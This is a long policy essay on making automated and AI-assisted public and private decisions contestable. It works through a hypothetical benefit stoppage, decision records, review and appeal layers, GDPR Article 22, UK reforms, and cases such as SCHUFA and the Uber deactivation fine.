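By the time her payments stop, Marie's record might contain the following fields.

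| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision and rule | Stop child benefit; claimant absent for more than 12 weeks |
| Inputs | Flight from Belfast to Málaga on 7 June; no return flight in data read on 28 September |
| System version | Matching rules 4.2 |
| Output | Probably abroad since 7 June |
| Notice | Letter posted on 1 October to the address on file |
| Claimant's response | Letter from the children's school, received on 14 October |
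| Human action | Officer 31 opened the file for four minutes on 27 October, read the school's letter, made no other checks and confirmed the stop |
| Reason | The letter shows where the children live, but not where their mother lives |
| Effect | Payments stopped on 1 November |
| Route of challenge | Appeals unit, by 1 December |

The entry for human action is the easiest to get wrong. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what people actually do, because practice tends to drift from the written procedure. If the software filled in "reviewed by an officer" automatically, the record would not show the four minutes.

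The inputs and version matter because both can change. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) argues that anyone examining a contested decision needs the inputs, relevant circumstances and system version from the time of the decision. By December, the agency may have received more travel data and moved to version 4.3. Rerunning Marie's case could then give a different answer without explaining the first one.

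Without a record, the deployer has to reconstruct its reasons, and an appeal body can't tell whether the data, the rule or the officer was at fault. Higher reliance calls for more technical detail, because there may be no one who remembers the case. When a decision must be more contestable, the claimant must be able to read the record, and the deployer must keep it until every deadline for a challenge has passed. But Cobbe and colleagues warn against logging everything. Too much detail can overwhelm reviewers, and a leak of Marie's record would reveal where she travelled.

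In the EU, a right to an explanation has taken effect before the duty to keep the records that would support it. Since 2 August 2026, people affected by certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems have had a right under the AI Act to have the deployer explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's client note, confirms that the duties for high-risk systems, including logging, have moved to 2 December 2027. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that nobody is required to keep the necessary record during the 16 months in between.

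The gap will narrow in 2027 but not close. The Act requires technical documentation to be kept for ten years but logs for only six months. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. A European standard on logging is in preparation, but its draft is not public. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* proposes 12 requirements, such as saving any outside data that a system consults and when it was read, but no provider has tried them yet.

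### What a decision record must preserve

A complete log can still leave a decision unclear. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) derives ten questions from four things a reader should be able to do with a record: explain the decision, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it.

1. What did someone assert, and who asserted it?
2. Why was the matter not already settled?
3. What material did the decision-maker use?
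4. Who or what decided?
5. Which rule applied, and how?
6. What status resulted, where does it hold and for how long?
7. What does the status not establish?
8. What must stay true for the status to hold?
9. Can someone repeat the reasoning, and which parts can't they repeat?
10. Where can someone challenge the decision, and on what grounds?

The seventh question is missing from Marie's record. Another office might read "absent for more than 12 weeks" as a finding that she emigrated or lied, and stop her housing support too. The record should state that the match shows only that the agency found no return flight.

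Software can check a record's form but not its truth. Brandes made 164 defective versions of three invented records. A standard format check rejected all 51 that lacked a required section and none of the other 113, which had empty answers or contradictions. Since Brandes chose the defects, the proportions don't show how often such a check would fail in real use. But the format check accepted even a record in which every answer was blank. A record that falsely reported a unanimous decision passed that check and three stricter ones. Detecting the false report would require a second record that the decision-maker did not write.

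### Reasons for the decision

The reasons should connect the facts to the rule and be the ones that led to the decision. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), which discusses AI-written explanations of official decisions, warns against justifications that an agency makes up afterwards to discourage appeals. It adds that explanations by human officials have the same problem, because courts can't easily find out what an official was really thinking.

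When a human reviews a machine's recommendation, a person who wants to contest the decision also has to understand how the reviewer used that recommendation, according to *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026). Marie therefore needs two reasons: the missing return flight and the officer's doubt about the school's letter. If she hears only about the flight, she may send proof of her bus journey when a payslip would have settled the matter.

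Giving decision-makers a form with a space for reasons does not ensure that they will provide any. Online platforms in the EU have to explain why they remove content or restrict accounts, and they send these statements to a public database. Brandes examined 25 statements from 25 platforms. Eighteen had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, and on a stricter reading, the number was 24. One platform had entered the French word for "empty" in the required field for the facts. The sample is small, and a language model classified the statements before Brandes checked the results.

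A person who isn't given reasons for a decision doesn't know which part of it to challenge, so they have to dispute everything in their appeal. The more the decision relies on the AI system, the more detail the reasons have to cover about the system's data and rules.

### Review before the decision takes effect

The reviewer needs enough power to reach a different result. In Marie's case that means being able to:

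- keep the payments going during the review
- see the travel data and not just the system's conclusion
- ask for payroll, school or medical records, and telephone the claimant
- reject the output without a supervisor's permission
- report a faulty match to the people who run the system.

Officer 31 had most of these powers but did not use them. A payroll search would have shown that Marie was working in Newry all summer. When this layer fails, people lose money while they wait for an appeal, and they have to do most of the remaining work of finding errors. In the table, this review is compulsory only at level 3 on both scales.

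Designers can let the reviewer challenge each step of the reasoning instead of accepting or rejecting the result as a whole. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) proposes this for AI agents that label data from heating and cooling equipment. The agents submit arguments for and against each possible label, and every argument cites a source and has a starting score. Before the system commits a label, a reviewer may accept, reject, change or add arguments. The system then recalculates the scores and keeps the rejected arguments in the record.

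Support strengthens an argument and attacks weaken it. Each round starts with the argument's starting score, adds 0.3 times the total strength of its supporters, and subtracts 0.3 times the total strength of its attackers. The logistic function then converts this sum into the argument's new strength, which is between 0 and 1. After ten rounds, each label's margin is the strength of the arguments for it minus the strength of those against it.

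In an invented warranty case, "sensor drift" initially scored higher than "damper linkage failure", 0.907 to 0.839. The reviewer rejected an argument based on a service bulletin that did not apply to the unit's serial number, and added a technician's note that a new sensor had not fixed the fault. The margin for sensor drift fell to −1.016, which put linkage failure first. Marie's reviewer could similarly reject the argument based on her missing return flight, since it is weak evidence about someone who can return by land.

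The pattern is still mostly a design. The working version runs the full process on a single data point, and Akhtar and Freeman have not measured its effect on workload or decision quality. The same agents write the arguments and assign their starting scores. The reviewer is an employee, so a benefit agency would have to add a way for claimants to submit their own arguments.

### Appeal to someone new

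Marie appeals on 10 November. Her appeal should go to someone who had no part in the first decision and does not report to Officer 31's manager. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for impartial reconsideration within a set time. It suggests that companies use a separate internal unit, with an ombudsman, tribunal or regulator above it, and that public agencies offer administrative or judicial review based on the record.

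The appeal officer needs all the reviewer's powers, plus the power to replace the decision and order back payment. Marie should be able to raise facts that the system never considered. Lawfare gives the example of a disability benefit that depends on medical necessity, where claimants should be able to prove that necessity with evidence beyond the factors in the software.

Starting an appeal should require less evidence than winning it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* separates a triggering standard, which requires a serious possibility of error, from an overturn standard, which requires enough evidence to reverse the decision. The school's letter clearly met the triggering standard, but Officer 31 applied something like the overturn standard and made no further checks.

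It also matters what an appeal examines. Aler Tubella and colleagues propose writing the legal requirements for a system as a precise specification and treating each challenge as a request to check whether the system followed it. Their example is Lufthansa, whose automatic pricing raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor went bankrupt. One possible rule would require prices to stay within 30% of the five-year average for the same seats and route.

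A check of this kind is quick and consistent, but it can find only violations of what the specification requires. If Marie's agency specified only that payments stop after 12 weeks abroad, the system would pass, because it applied that rule correctly to incomplete data. If the specification required two independent signs of absence, the check would find a violation. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their method to work best for clear rules that depend little on the outside world, and a dispute about where someone lives does not fit that description.

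Without a working appeal, the deployer may never find out that a decision needs correction. If the AI recommended or determined the result, the appeal officer has to check evidence beyond the AI's output. In Marie's case, the payroll records are enough. AI could also help people prepare their appeals. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests tools that explain the procedure and point out what further evidence might help, but don't advise people whether to appeal.

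### Correction and remedy

Marie wins her appeal on 8 December. The agency resumes her payments, pays the missing five weeks and refunds her overdraft fees. It also has to notify any office that received the result of the match, and to correct the match so that the next run doesn't stop her payments again. Because a successful appeal does her little good if the money never arrives, the record should show each step.

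Because the output determined the result, other people probably suffered the same error. The agency should look for claimants near the border who have an outbound flight and no return flight, and restore their payments without waiting for them to appeal. A good record makes this search possible. Akhtar and Freeman propose something similar for past decisions that their agents use as precedents. If a reviewer withdraws a precedent, the system marks for review the decisions that relied on it.

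Correcting a system can take years if it depends on outside pressure. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) lists dozens of disputes over AI and automated systems and their outcomes. The dispute over fraud detection in Dutch childcare benefits lasted eight years, and the one over Arkansas's algorithm for allocating home care lasted seven. Both led to compensation and the end of the system, but families had to cope in the meantime.

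### Monitoring and outside audit

An agency can't tell from appeals how many people accepted a wrong decision, so its monitoring needs a random sample of all decisions, including those about people who never replied. It should also track how long officers spend on each file, how often they depart from the AI's output, how long appeals take and how many succeed. If most officers confirm a stop within four minutes, the agency should treat its reliance on the AI as level 3, whatever the written procedure.

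Monitoring has to become more frequent as reliance rises, because a fault in one night's data could automatically stop thousands of payments. A greater need for contestability is a reason to involve an outside auditor, who can compare the agency's records with evidence the agency does not control. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners in which some described colleagues adjusting or falsifying records. In one account, someone changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

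### From design principles to a score

Most of these layers have roots in earlier research on contestable AI. In 2023 Alfrink and colleagues published a framework based on a review of papers from 2016 to 2021. It describes five features of a contestable system:

- built-in safeguards that limit what the system can do alone, such as a second system that sends disagreements to a person
- interactive controls for correcting or overriding outputs
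- explanations that include a justification
- a way to request human review and argue the case
- tools that let outsiders examine the system.

Six development practices go with these safeguards. Developers anticipate the system's effects and set limits in advance. They let the people affected argue about how the data and model represent them, and they check quality before launch and again after it. They also train users to reduce the remaining risks and give third parties a role in oversight.

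The framework gives better guidance than a list of layers on how to build a system, especially on involving people before the design is settled. It is less useful as a checklist for a single case because it treats notice as part of explanations and remedy as part of human review. A deployer could therefore appear to have all five features while neglecting notice and remedy. Alfrink and colleagues left validation to later work, and many of the papers they reviewed had no empirical test either.

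The Contestability Assessment Scale from *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable* turns similar ideas into a score from 0 to 1. A questionnaire awards points for eight properties. Each result, as a share of the maximum, counts according to a fixed weight:

CAS = Σ (weight × points ÷ maximum points)

The paper scores three illustrative systems.

| Property | Weight | X-ray diagnosis | Loan approval | News recommendation |
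|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 0.30 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Openness to contestation | 0.12 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Traceability | 0.12 | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Built-in safeguards | 0.12 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Adaptivity | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Auditing | 0.10 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Ease of contestation | 0.07 | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
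| Explanation quality | 0.07 | 25 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | **0.551** | **0.513** | **0.376** |

The last two totals come from adding up the rows. The paper prints 0.44 for loans and 0.32 for news, which do not match its own figures.

The questionnaire is a practical way to find gaps, but the total score can mislead. The X-ray system scores highest even though patients have no way to challenge it. Because the score is a sum, strong layers can make up for a missing one. A system with full marks for everything except openness and ease of contestation would score 0.81, even though nobody could contest its decisions. The weights can also mislead designers about priorities. Making the X-ray model explainable by design would add 0.15. A package of changes that includes a formal appeal process raises the points for ease of contestation from 2 to 5, but that increase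 adds only 0.021 to the score.

The same paper also has a matrix with three levels of AI reliance and three of contestability. It is the closest published scheme to the table of minimum safeguards and an exception among earlier two-scale schemes. But its reliance scale measures whether people could do the task without AI. By that measure, Marie's agency would have low or medium reliance, because an official could compare travel records by hand, even though the match alone stops the payments. The contestability scale also mixes how contestable a decision needs to be with how contestable the system makes it. One cell covers highly autonomous systems with little recourse, with a note that this combination is generally undesirable where the impact is high.

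### How many errors remain

Suppose a deployer makes 10,000 decisions and gets 5% of them, or 500, wrong, each to the disadvantage of the person affected. Review before the decisions take effect catches 40% of the errors, or 200. Of the 300 people harmed by the rest, 10% appeal, and 70% of those 30 people win. Appeals therefore correct 21 errors, and 279 of the 500 remain.

If N is the number of decisions, e the error rate, r the share of errors that review catches, a the share of harmed people who appeal and w the share of appeals that succeed, then:

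errors left = N × e × (1 − r) × (1 − a × w)

All the rates are assumptions, but the formula shows where an improvement would matter. The table shows the effect of raising r, a and w by 20 percentage points, one at a time.

| Change | Errors left | Further errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 279 | 0 |
| 90% of appeals succeed instead of 70% | 273 | 6 |
| 30% of harmed people appeal instead of 10% | 237 | 42 |
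| Review catches 60% of errors instead of 40% | 186 | 93 |

Better review helps most because it applies to all 500 errors, whereas only 30 people appeal. It also prevents harm that an appeal would correct later. Even if every appeal succeeded, 270 errors would remain. Cutting the system's error rate by a third would also reduce the remaining errors to 186, as would using successful appeals to search for and find a third of the 279 errors that remain. The search may be the cheapest of these changes if many errors have the same cause.

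Multiplying the layers' miss rates underestimates the remaining errors when the layers fail for the same reason. Suppose the deployer adds a second reviewer who also catches 40% of errors. Multiplying gives 500 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 180 errors after both reviews. But suppose half of the 500 errors are visible in the file, such as a mistyped date, and half are like Marie's, where the file looks fine and the missing fact is elsewhere. Each reviewer reads only the file and catches 80% of the visible errors and none of the hidden ones, so either reviewer alone would still catch 40% of the 500. The first reviewer leaves 50 visible and 250 hidden errors. The second catches 40 of the visible ones, so 260 errors remain instead of 180.

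An appeal body that reads only the same file has the same weakness. If there is one reviewer and the 30 appeals are spread in proportion to the remaining errors, 5 appeals would concern visible errors and 25 would concern hidden ones. At most 5 appeals could succeed, leaving at least 295 errors instead of 279. Akhtar and Freeman note a similar problem in their scoring, where two arguments from the same warranty claim can raise a label's margin without adding independent support.

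Layers can also share a channel, such as a letter. If the agency has an old address for Marie, she misses the warning, the reasons and the deadline for appeal. A text message or a phone call would make the layers less dependent on a single letter. Reviewers and appeal officers also need evidence from a different source to catch hidden errors. A payroll search could have cleared Marie at either stage, because her employer's records do not depend on which airport she used.

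## Setting safeguards by a legal line: decisions without meaningful human involvement

Under the table of minimum safeguards, an agency like Marie's assigns its own levels, and if it sets one too low, she loses a warning or an appeal. A single legal line removes that choice by defining one kind of decision and requiring the same protections for every decision of that kind. In the EU and the UK, data protection law draws the line at solely automated decisions with significant effects.

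### The case for one line

A legal line gives the decision subject a definite claim. If a courier loses access to a delivery app and nobody at the company made the decision, the courier can ask for a person to look at it, without having to work out whether it deserves a 2 or a 3 for contestability. A court can also establish who opened a file, what they read and whether they had the power to reach a different result. It would struggle to rule that a company should have chosen 3 instead of 2, since there is no agreed way to set the level.

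A legal line also gives companies less room to reduce their own obligations. Under a graded scheme, a company could describe a harm as moderate or an output as only a recommendation, and outsiders might never notice. Such descriptions should make no difference to whether a decision falls under the legal line. The EU's data protection authorities warned in their 2017 guidelines that an organisation can't avoid the rule "by fabricating human involvement".

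In *Explaining automated decision-making*, Rijo (2026) traces the idea of regulating decisions made without meaningful human involvement to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing an assessment of someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. An EU directive extended the principle to other decisions in 1995, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took it over in 2018. California has adopted its own rules on automated decisions, with duties that start in January 2027.

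A right of this kind is useful only to people who know they have it. In a survey the Dutch data protection authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents did not know they could ask for human intervention (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026). The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights says in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them. A graded scheme would hardly do better, because people would have more rules to learn.

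### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when automated processing alone produces a decision that has a legal effect on someone or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. The legal line therefore depends on both reliance and what is at stake, but it reduces each to a yes-or-no question.

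A decision that meets all three conditions is unlawful unless it falls under one of three exceptions:

- it is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it
- the person has given explicit consent.

A deployer that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable protections. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

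The 2017 guidelines treat the article's "right not to be subject to" such decisions as a prohibition, so a company breaks the law even if nobody complains. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, took the same view in 2023. The wording could also mean that a company breaks the law only if the person objects.

The European Commission proposed rewriting the article in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. PPC Land explains that the new text would replace the right with a list of conditions under which a company may automate a decision, and would make clear that a company may do so even if a person could have made the decision. That would make the contract exception easier to use, because a regulator could no longer object that the company had staff who could do the job. The change had not taken effect by October 2026, when Rijo still described the existing exceptions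 as the law. The amendments that postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems came from a separate proposal.

### When a credit score counts as a decision

Two companies cannot both deny having made a "solely" automated decision just because one calculated the score and an employee of the other refused the loan. The Court of Justice rejected that argument in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency.

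SCHUFA gave a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, it outlined its method but withheld the factors and their weights. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. The Court of Justice was also concerned that consumers would otherwise have no way to get an explanation of their score. The bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA wouldn't have to because it would not count as having made a decision.

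The ruling made actual reliance part of the legal test. Bank staff may have been free to lend to people with low scores, but this did not help SCHUFA because they hardly ever did so. On the three-level scale, such a score has reliance 3 even if the bank calls it a recommendation in its written procedure.

The Court set no percentage for "strongly". A lender that approves a fifth of low scorers after reading their bank statements can't tell from the ruling whether it relies "strongly" on the score. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies when the same organisation calculates the score and makes the decision. The gap that concerned the Court would be smaller in that case, because that organisation has all the information.

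In February 2025 the Court ruled on what a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had automatically rated the customer a poor risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such a decision. The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a form the customer can understand. Neither a mathematical formula nor a technical description of every step is enough. An agency might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result.

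An agency can no longer refuse to answer by claiming a trade secret. It has to submit the disputed details to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to provide a proper explanation.

The explanation the Court suggested helps more with algorithmic recourse than with contesting a decision. A customer who has paid late twice may benefit from learning that a clean record would have been enough. But if the customer has never paid late, they first need to know that the agency has two late payments on file and where that information came from.

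### The UK's four safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D on 5 February 2026. Under Article 22A, a deployer judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far it reached the decision through profiling. Article 22B restricts decisions that use sensitive data, and Article 22C sets out the safeguards. Article 22D lets ministers add safeguards or specify cases that do or don't count as having meaningful human involvement, without a new Act of Parliament.

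| | EU, Article 22 | UK, Articles 22A to 22D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A ban with three exceptions | Permission, on condition that safeguards are in place |
| Sensitive data | Explicit consent or a substantial public interest | Similar restrictions |
| Human intervention on request | Yes, if the exception is contract or consent | Yes |
| Information about the individual decision | Mainly through a request for access | The deployer must provide it |

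The UK lets deployers automate decisions in more circumstances, but in one respect its safeguards are easier to use. Under the ICO's March 2026 draft guidance, a deployer must tell people about an automated decision when it gives them the result, without waiting for a request. A general privacy notice is not enough, because the deployer must explain which factors contributed to the person's result and whether another organisation's data influenced it.

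The other three safeguards enable people to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. The ICO expects many people to use all three at once. It distinguishes human intervention, which a person requests after an automated decision, from human involvement, which takes place while the deployer is making the decision. Human involvement can keep the decision outside the rules. The reviewer who carries out an intervention needs training, authority to change the result and access to the original data, and must consider any new evidence. Spot checks don't count as intervention, because the person affected can't start one.

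If Marie's agency stopped her payments automatically under these rules, it would have to tell her that travel data had led to the result. She could then send a payslip and ask for a person to review the decision. But the safeguards apply to decisions the agency has already taken, so her payments could stop before she had a chance to respond. The ICO allows the agency a month to respond to her request, and two more if the request is complex, so a family could go three months without the money even if the agency met every deadline. This would fall short of the minimum safeguards in the table for a decision at level 3 on both scales. The ICO also doesn't require the reviewer to be independent of the team that runs the system.

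A tenant rejected by a letting agent's software gets the same four safeguards as Marie. The ICO introduces some grading by saying that how a deployer lets people make representations should depend on the decision's effect and on whether they could reverse or reduce that effect in time. An agency that took this seriously might send a warning first, but a court would find this harder to enforce than the four safeguards.

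### Uber's automatic deactivations

The second-largest fine so far under the GDPR was for breaching Article 22. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* summarizes the Dutch data protection authority's decision, which covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated them if ratings stayed low. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were inactive.

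Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gives examples of what the systems treated as fraud. They flagged drivers who seemed to take detours to raise the fare, or to accept trips they did not intend to complete. Both can have innocent explanations, such as a closed road or a passenger who never appears, which a driver could have given if asked.

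The Dutch data protection authority found that the deactivations were automated decisions because of a "complete absence of human intervention", according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority that received the original complaint. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. It fined Uber €824,990,000, which PPC Land puts at about 1.85% of the company's 2025 turnover, against a maximum of 4%.

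Uber has stopped the conduct but has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. The company disputes some of the facts, and told Sterling that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also considers the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out other years and suspensions for suspected fraud.

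The case supports the argument that a legal line is enforceable, because the Dutch authority did not need to grade the harm or assess how accurate the fraud detection was. But this was the easiest kind of case, because the authority found no human involvement and so did not have to decide whether it was meaningful. If Uber had employed staff to confirm each deactivation in a few seconds, the authority would have needed much more evidence about what those staff did.

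Enforcement was also slow. An association representing more than 170 French drivers complained in 2020, and the fine followed in August 2026. The fine doesn't compensate the drivers, so PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

The UK's present rules might have led to a different result. Uber could have automated the deactivations without relying on an exception, provided it told drivers about each decision and let them make their case to a person with the power to reverse it. A driver would still have lost income until that person replied.

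### What makes human involvement meaningful

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has tried to define the human involvement that takes a decision outside Article 22. Its consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), is for people who design or carry out reviews, and its criteria fall into four groups.

| Group | What the deployer should consider |
|---|---|
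| Human | Whether reviewers can weigh all relevant factors, use their own judgement and understand the task |
| Technology and design | Automation bias and its opposite, undue distrust of algorithms; the interface; the amount, order and context of the data; routine |
| Process | The timing of the review, workload, authority and support |
| Governance | How the deployer introduces the review, trains reviewers, and tests and monitors their work |

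Several of the authority's examples concern information that the algorithm lacks. In one, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, but a reviewer notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another, an address field is blank because the person's address is protected, and an algorithm could treat the blank as suspicious. A reviewer needs permission to look beyond the algorithm's data, and sometimes to contact the person. If reviewers are not free to decide what is relevant, the decision may still count as solely automated.

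Reviewers can also have enough information but too little freedom to use it. In the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' insurance example, an intermediary tells its reviewers not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. In a recruitment example, an interviewer doubts a candidate's leadership but hesitates because an algorithm has given the candidate a score of 9. An impression is harder to explain than a score, so the interviewer may defer to the score even with full authority to reject it.

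The authority doesn't assume that more human judgement is always better, since reviewers have their own biases and a request for more information can burden the person. It expects meaningful review to be easier to organise for fixed-rule systems than for machine learning, where the link between input and output is harder to see. HMRC's data match is a partial exception because its rule was simple but the problem came from missing data.

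These criteria weaken the argument that a line is simple to apply. The authority says its draft is not a checklist and that the answer depends on the circumstances of each case. In Marie's case, Officer 31's powers suggest meaningful involvement, but the four-minute review suggests otherwise, and no rule determines which counts for more. The deployer must judge first, as it would under a graded scheme. Many of the employers the ICO spoke to about recruitment had probably put themselves on the wrong side of the line without realising it.

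Misclassifying a decision also has worse consequences under a legal line than under a graded scale. A deployer that rates a decision 2 instead of 3 for reliance omits some safeguards, but one that wrongly considers its human involvement meaningful omits all the safeguards reserved for decisions without it.

### The drop in protection when a person signs

Huq (2026) points out in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that the four UK safeguards do not apply to a decision with meaningful human involvement, even if AI materially influenced the result. Suppose two lenders use the same credit model. One refuses 1,000 applicants automatically. The other has trained staff properly review 1,000 similar refusals, and they change 20. The remaining 980 get the same result as they would have from the first lender, but have no right under Article 22C to be told how it came about or to ask for another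 review.

The second lender's review helped 20 people, and the law gives lenders a reason to provide it. But the legal line also lets lenders substitute human involvement for a chance to point out errors, and an applicant with somebody else's debt on file needs that chance whether a person or a program refused the loan.

People keep some rights when a human is meaningfully involved in the decision. They can still ask for a copy of their data and have errors corrected, and the EU AI Act's right to an explanation can apply even if a human made the final decision. But a refusal letter signed by an official gives them little reason to suspect that AI was involved, so they may not know enough to use these rights.

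Palmiotto argues that the legal category of automated decisions misses most of what public bodies do with these systems, because the systems usually assist officials instead of replacing them. Palmiotto's taxonomy therefore starts with the system's role in the procedure, then identifies the rights it may threaten and the law that governs that procedure. Approving a residence application, sorting applications into queues and producing evidence about an asylum seeker's language can each threaten different rights. A wrong language result, for instance, may undermine an asylum seeker's credibility, while sorting by nationality raises a question of discrimination. The taxonomy gives a regulator a better idea of what to look for than a single legal line does, but it doesn't determine which safeguards each use should have.

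The UK's visa-streaming tool rated each applicant's risk before a human decided the application. The campaigners who challenged it argued that its ratings could reinforce themselves, because past refusals influenced how it rated later applicants of the same nationality.

Suppose 20% of applications from each of two countries have a flaw that justifies refusal. Officials examine the first country's applications closely and find every flaw, but they find only half the flaws in the second country's. They refuse 20% of the first group and 10% of the second. The next year's data make applicants from the first country look twice as risky, although both groups had the same rate of flaws. This can happen even if every official thought carefully about each file and had good grounds for every refusal.

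Someone could argue from SCHUFA that the rating itself was a decision if officials drew strongly on it. That would be hard to prove, because officials also read the applications and the rating mainly affected how closely they read them. The SCHUFA ruling came after the UK left the EU, so UK courts may consider it but don't have to follow it. The campaigners relied mainly on equality law, which applies whether or not a human decides. The Home Office dropped the tool before any court ruled, so there was no judgment that other applicants could use.

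### What administrative law still requires of the official

Defenders of a single line can reply that other laws still bind an official who signs off on a decision. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), for example, considers two tools under human rights law, public law, data protection law and the public sector equality duty. Public law requires officials to make reasonable inquiries before deciding, and Huq argues that this duty covers the AI system as well as the facts of the case.

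The duty comes from a 1970s dispute about schools in Tameside, near Manchester. The council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensive schools, but a newly elected council decided to keep the grammar schools. It had to select pupils before the school year began, and teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the new council's plan unreasonable and ordered the council to return to the original scheme.

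Lord Diplock, one of the judges in the House of Lords, examined the order by asking whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The right question was whether the council was acting unreasonably, and a selection process could be imperfect without being unreasonable. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not informed himself properly, because he had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers.

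The same reasoning can apply to an official who acts on an AI output. An official who asks only whether the travel data contain a return flight is asking the wrong question if the law makes the benefit depend on residence. Reasonable steps might include checking payroll records and finding out how often the match is wrong about people who live near a land border. Whether HMRC's suspensions were unlawful would depend on the power it used. A power to suspend the benefit whenever there is doubt about entitlement requires less inquiry than a power to end it.

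The law firm Browne Jacobson gives councils similar advice in *AI in local decision making*. A council that can't explain where an important input came from, or how good it is, may struggle to show that it informed itself properly. A supplier's assurance that its product is accurate would be weak evidence if nobody at the council had asked how the supplier tested it.

In Huq's version, how much an official must find out about the system depends on the law that gives them the power to decide and on how heavily they rely on the system. The duty is therefore a matter of degree, like the reliance scale. A caseworker who treats a language result as one piece of evidence among many would need to know less about the tool than one who refuses asylum mainly because of it.

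The courts leave public bodies considerable freedom to decide what to investigate. In a 2014 case about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that a public body does not have to make further inquiries just because they would have been sensible. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision, and suggests closer review where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is strict enough, because heavy reliance on an AI system makes information about its reliability central to a rational decision.

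The two views could lead to different results if an official had made only weak inquiries. Suppose the supplier tells the official that a fraud model is right 95% of the time, and the official asks nothing more. A court applying the ordinary standard might accept that as rational. Under closer review, it could ask whether the figure also holds for people like the claimant, and whether 95% is good enough to stop a family's income. Huq could reply that the answers to these questions are also central when the official relies on little else, but the claimant would have to persuade a court that no reasonable official would have stopped there.

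Even a strong duty to inquire is a poor replacement for the lost safeguards. Claimants have to suspect that AI influenced the decision, but Article 22C no longer requires anyone to give them information about it. In England and Wales, they normally have at most three months to apply for judicial review, and the cost deters many people with small claims. A claimant who wins usually gets a fresh decision from the same public body, which may reach the same result after better inquiries.

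The Tameside duty also binds only bodies that exercise public functions. A bank employee who signs a refusal recommended by a credit model has no such duty, and neither does a recruiter who confirms a ranking. Applicants have to rely on discrimination law, general data protection rules and whatever complaints procedure the company offers.

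## Setting safeguards by the impact of the decision

When a bank refuses a family a mortgage, the family loses the same house whether a program or an employee made the decision. Under grading by impact, the deployer assigns each system or decision an impact level based on such losses, and that level determines which protections the deployer owes people.

### Why the stakes might come first

Under UK law, rejected applicants lose the four safeguards if a lender's staff properly review its refusals. If safeguards depended on the decision's impact, those applicants would have the same protection as people refused by a program alone, and the lender could not avoid the safeguards by having staff sign off on refusals.

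Impact is also easier to judge before launch than reliance is. A benefit agency knows in advance what a payment is worth, how long an appeal usually takes and whether it can pay arrears. None of these facts changed at HMRC when it moved its payroll check to the end of the process, although its reliance on the travel data did. Safeguards based on impact would have stayed in place even if nobody had noticed the change.

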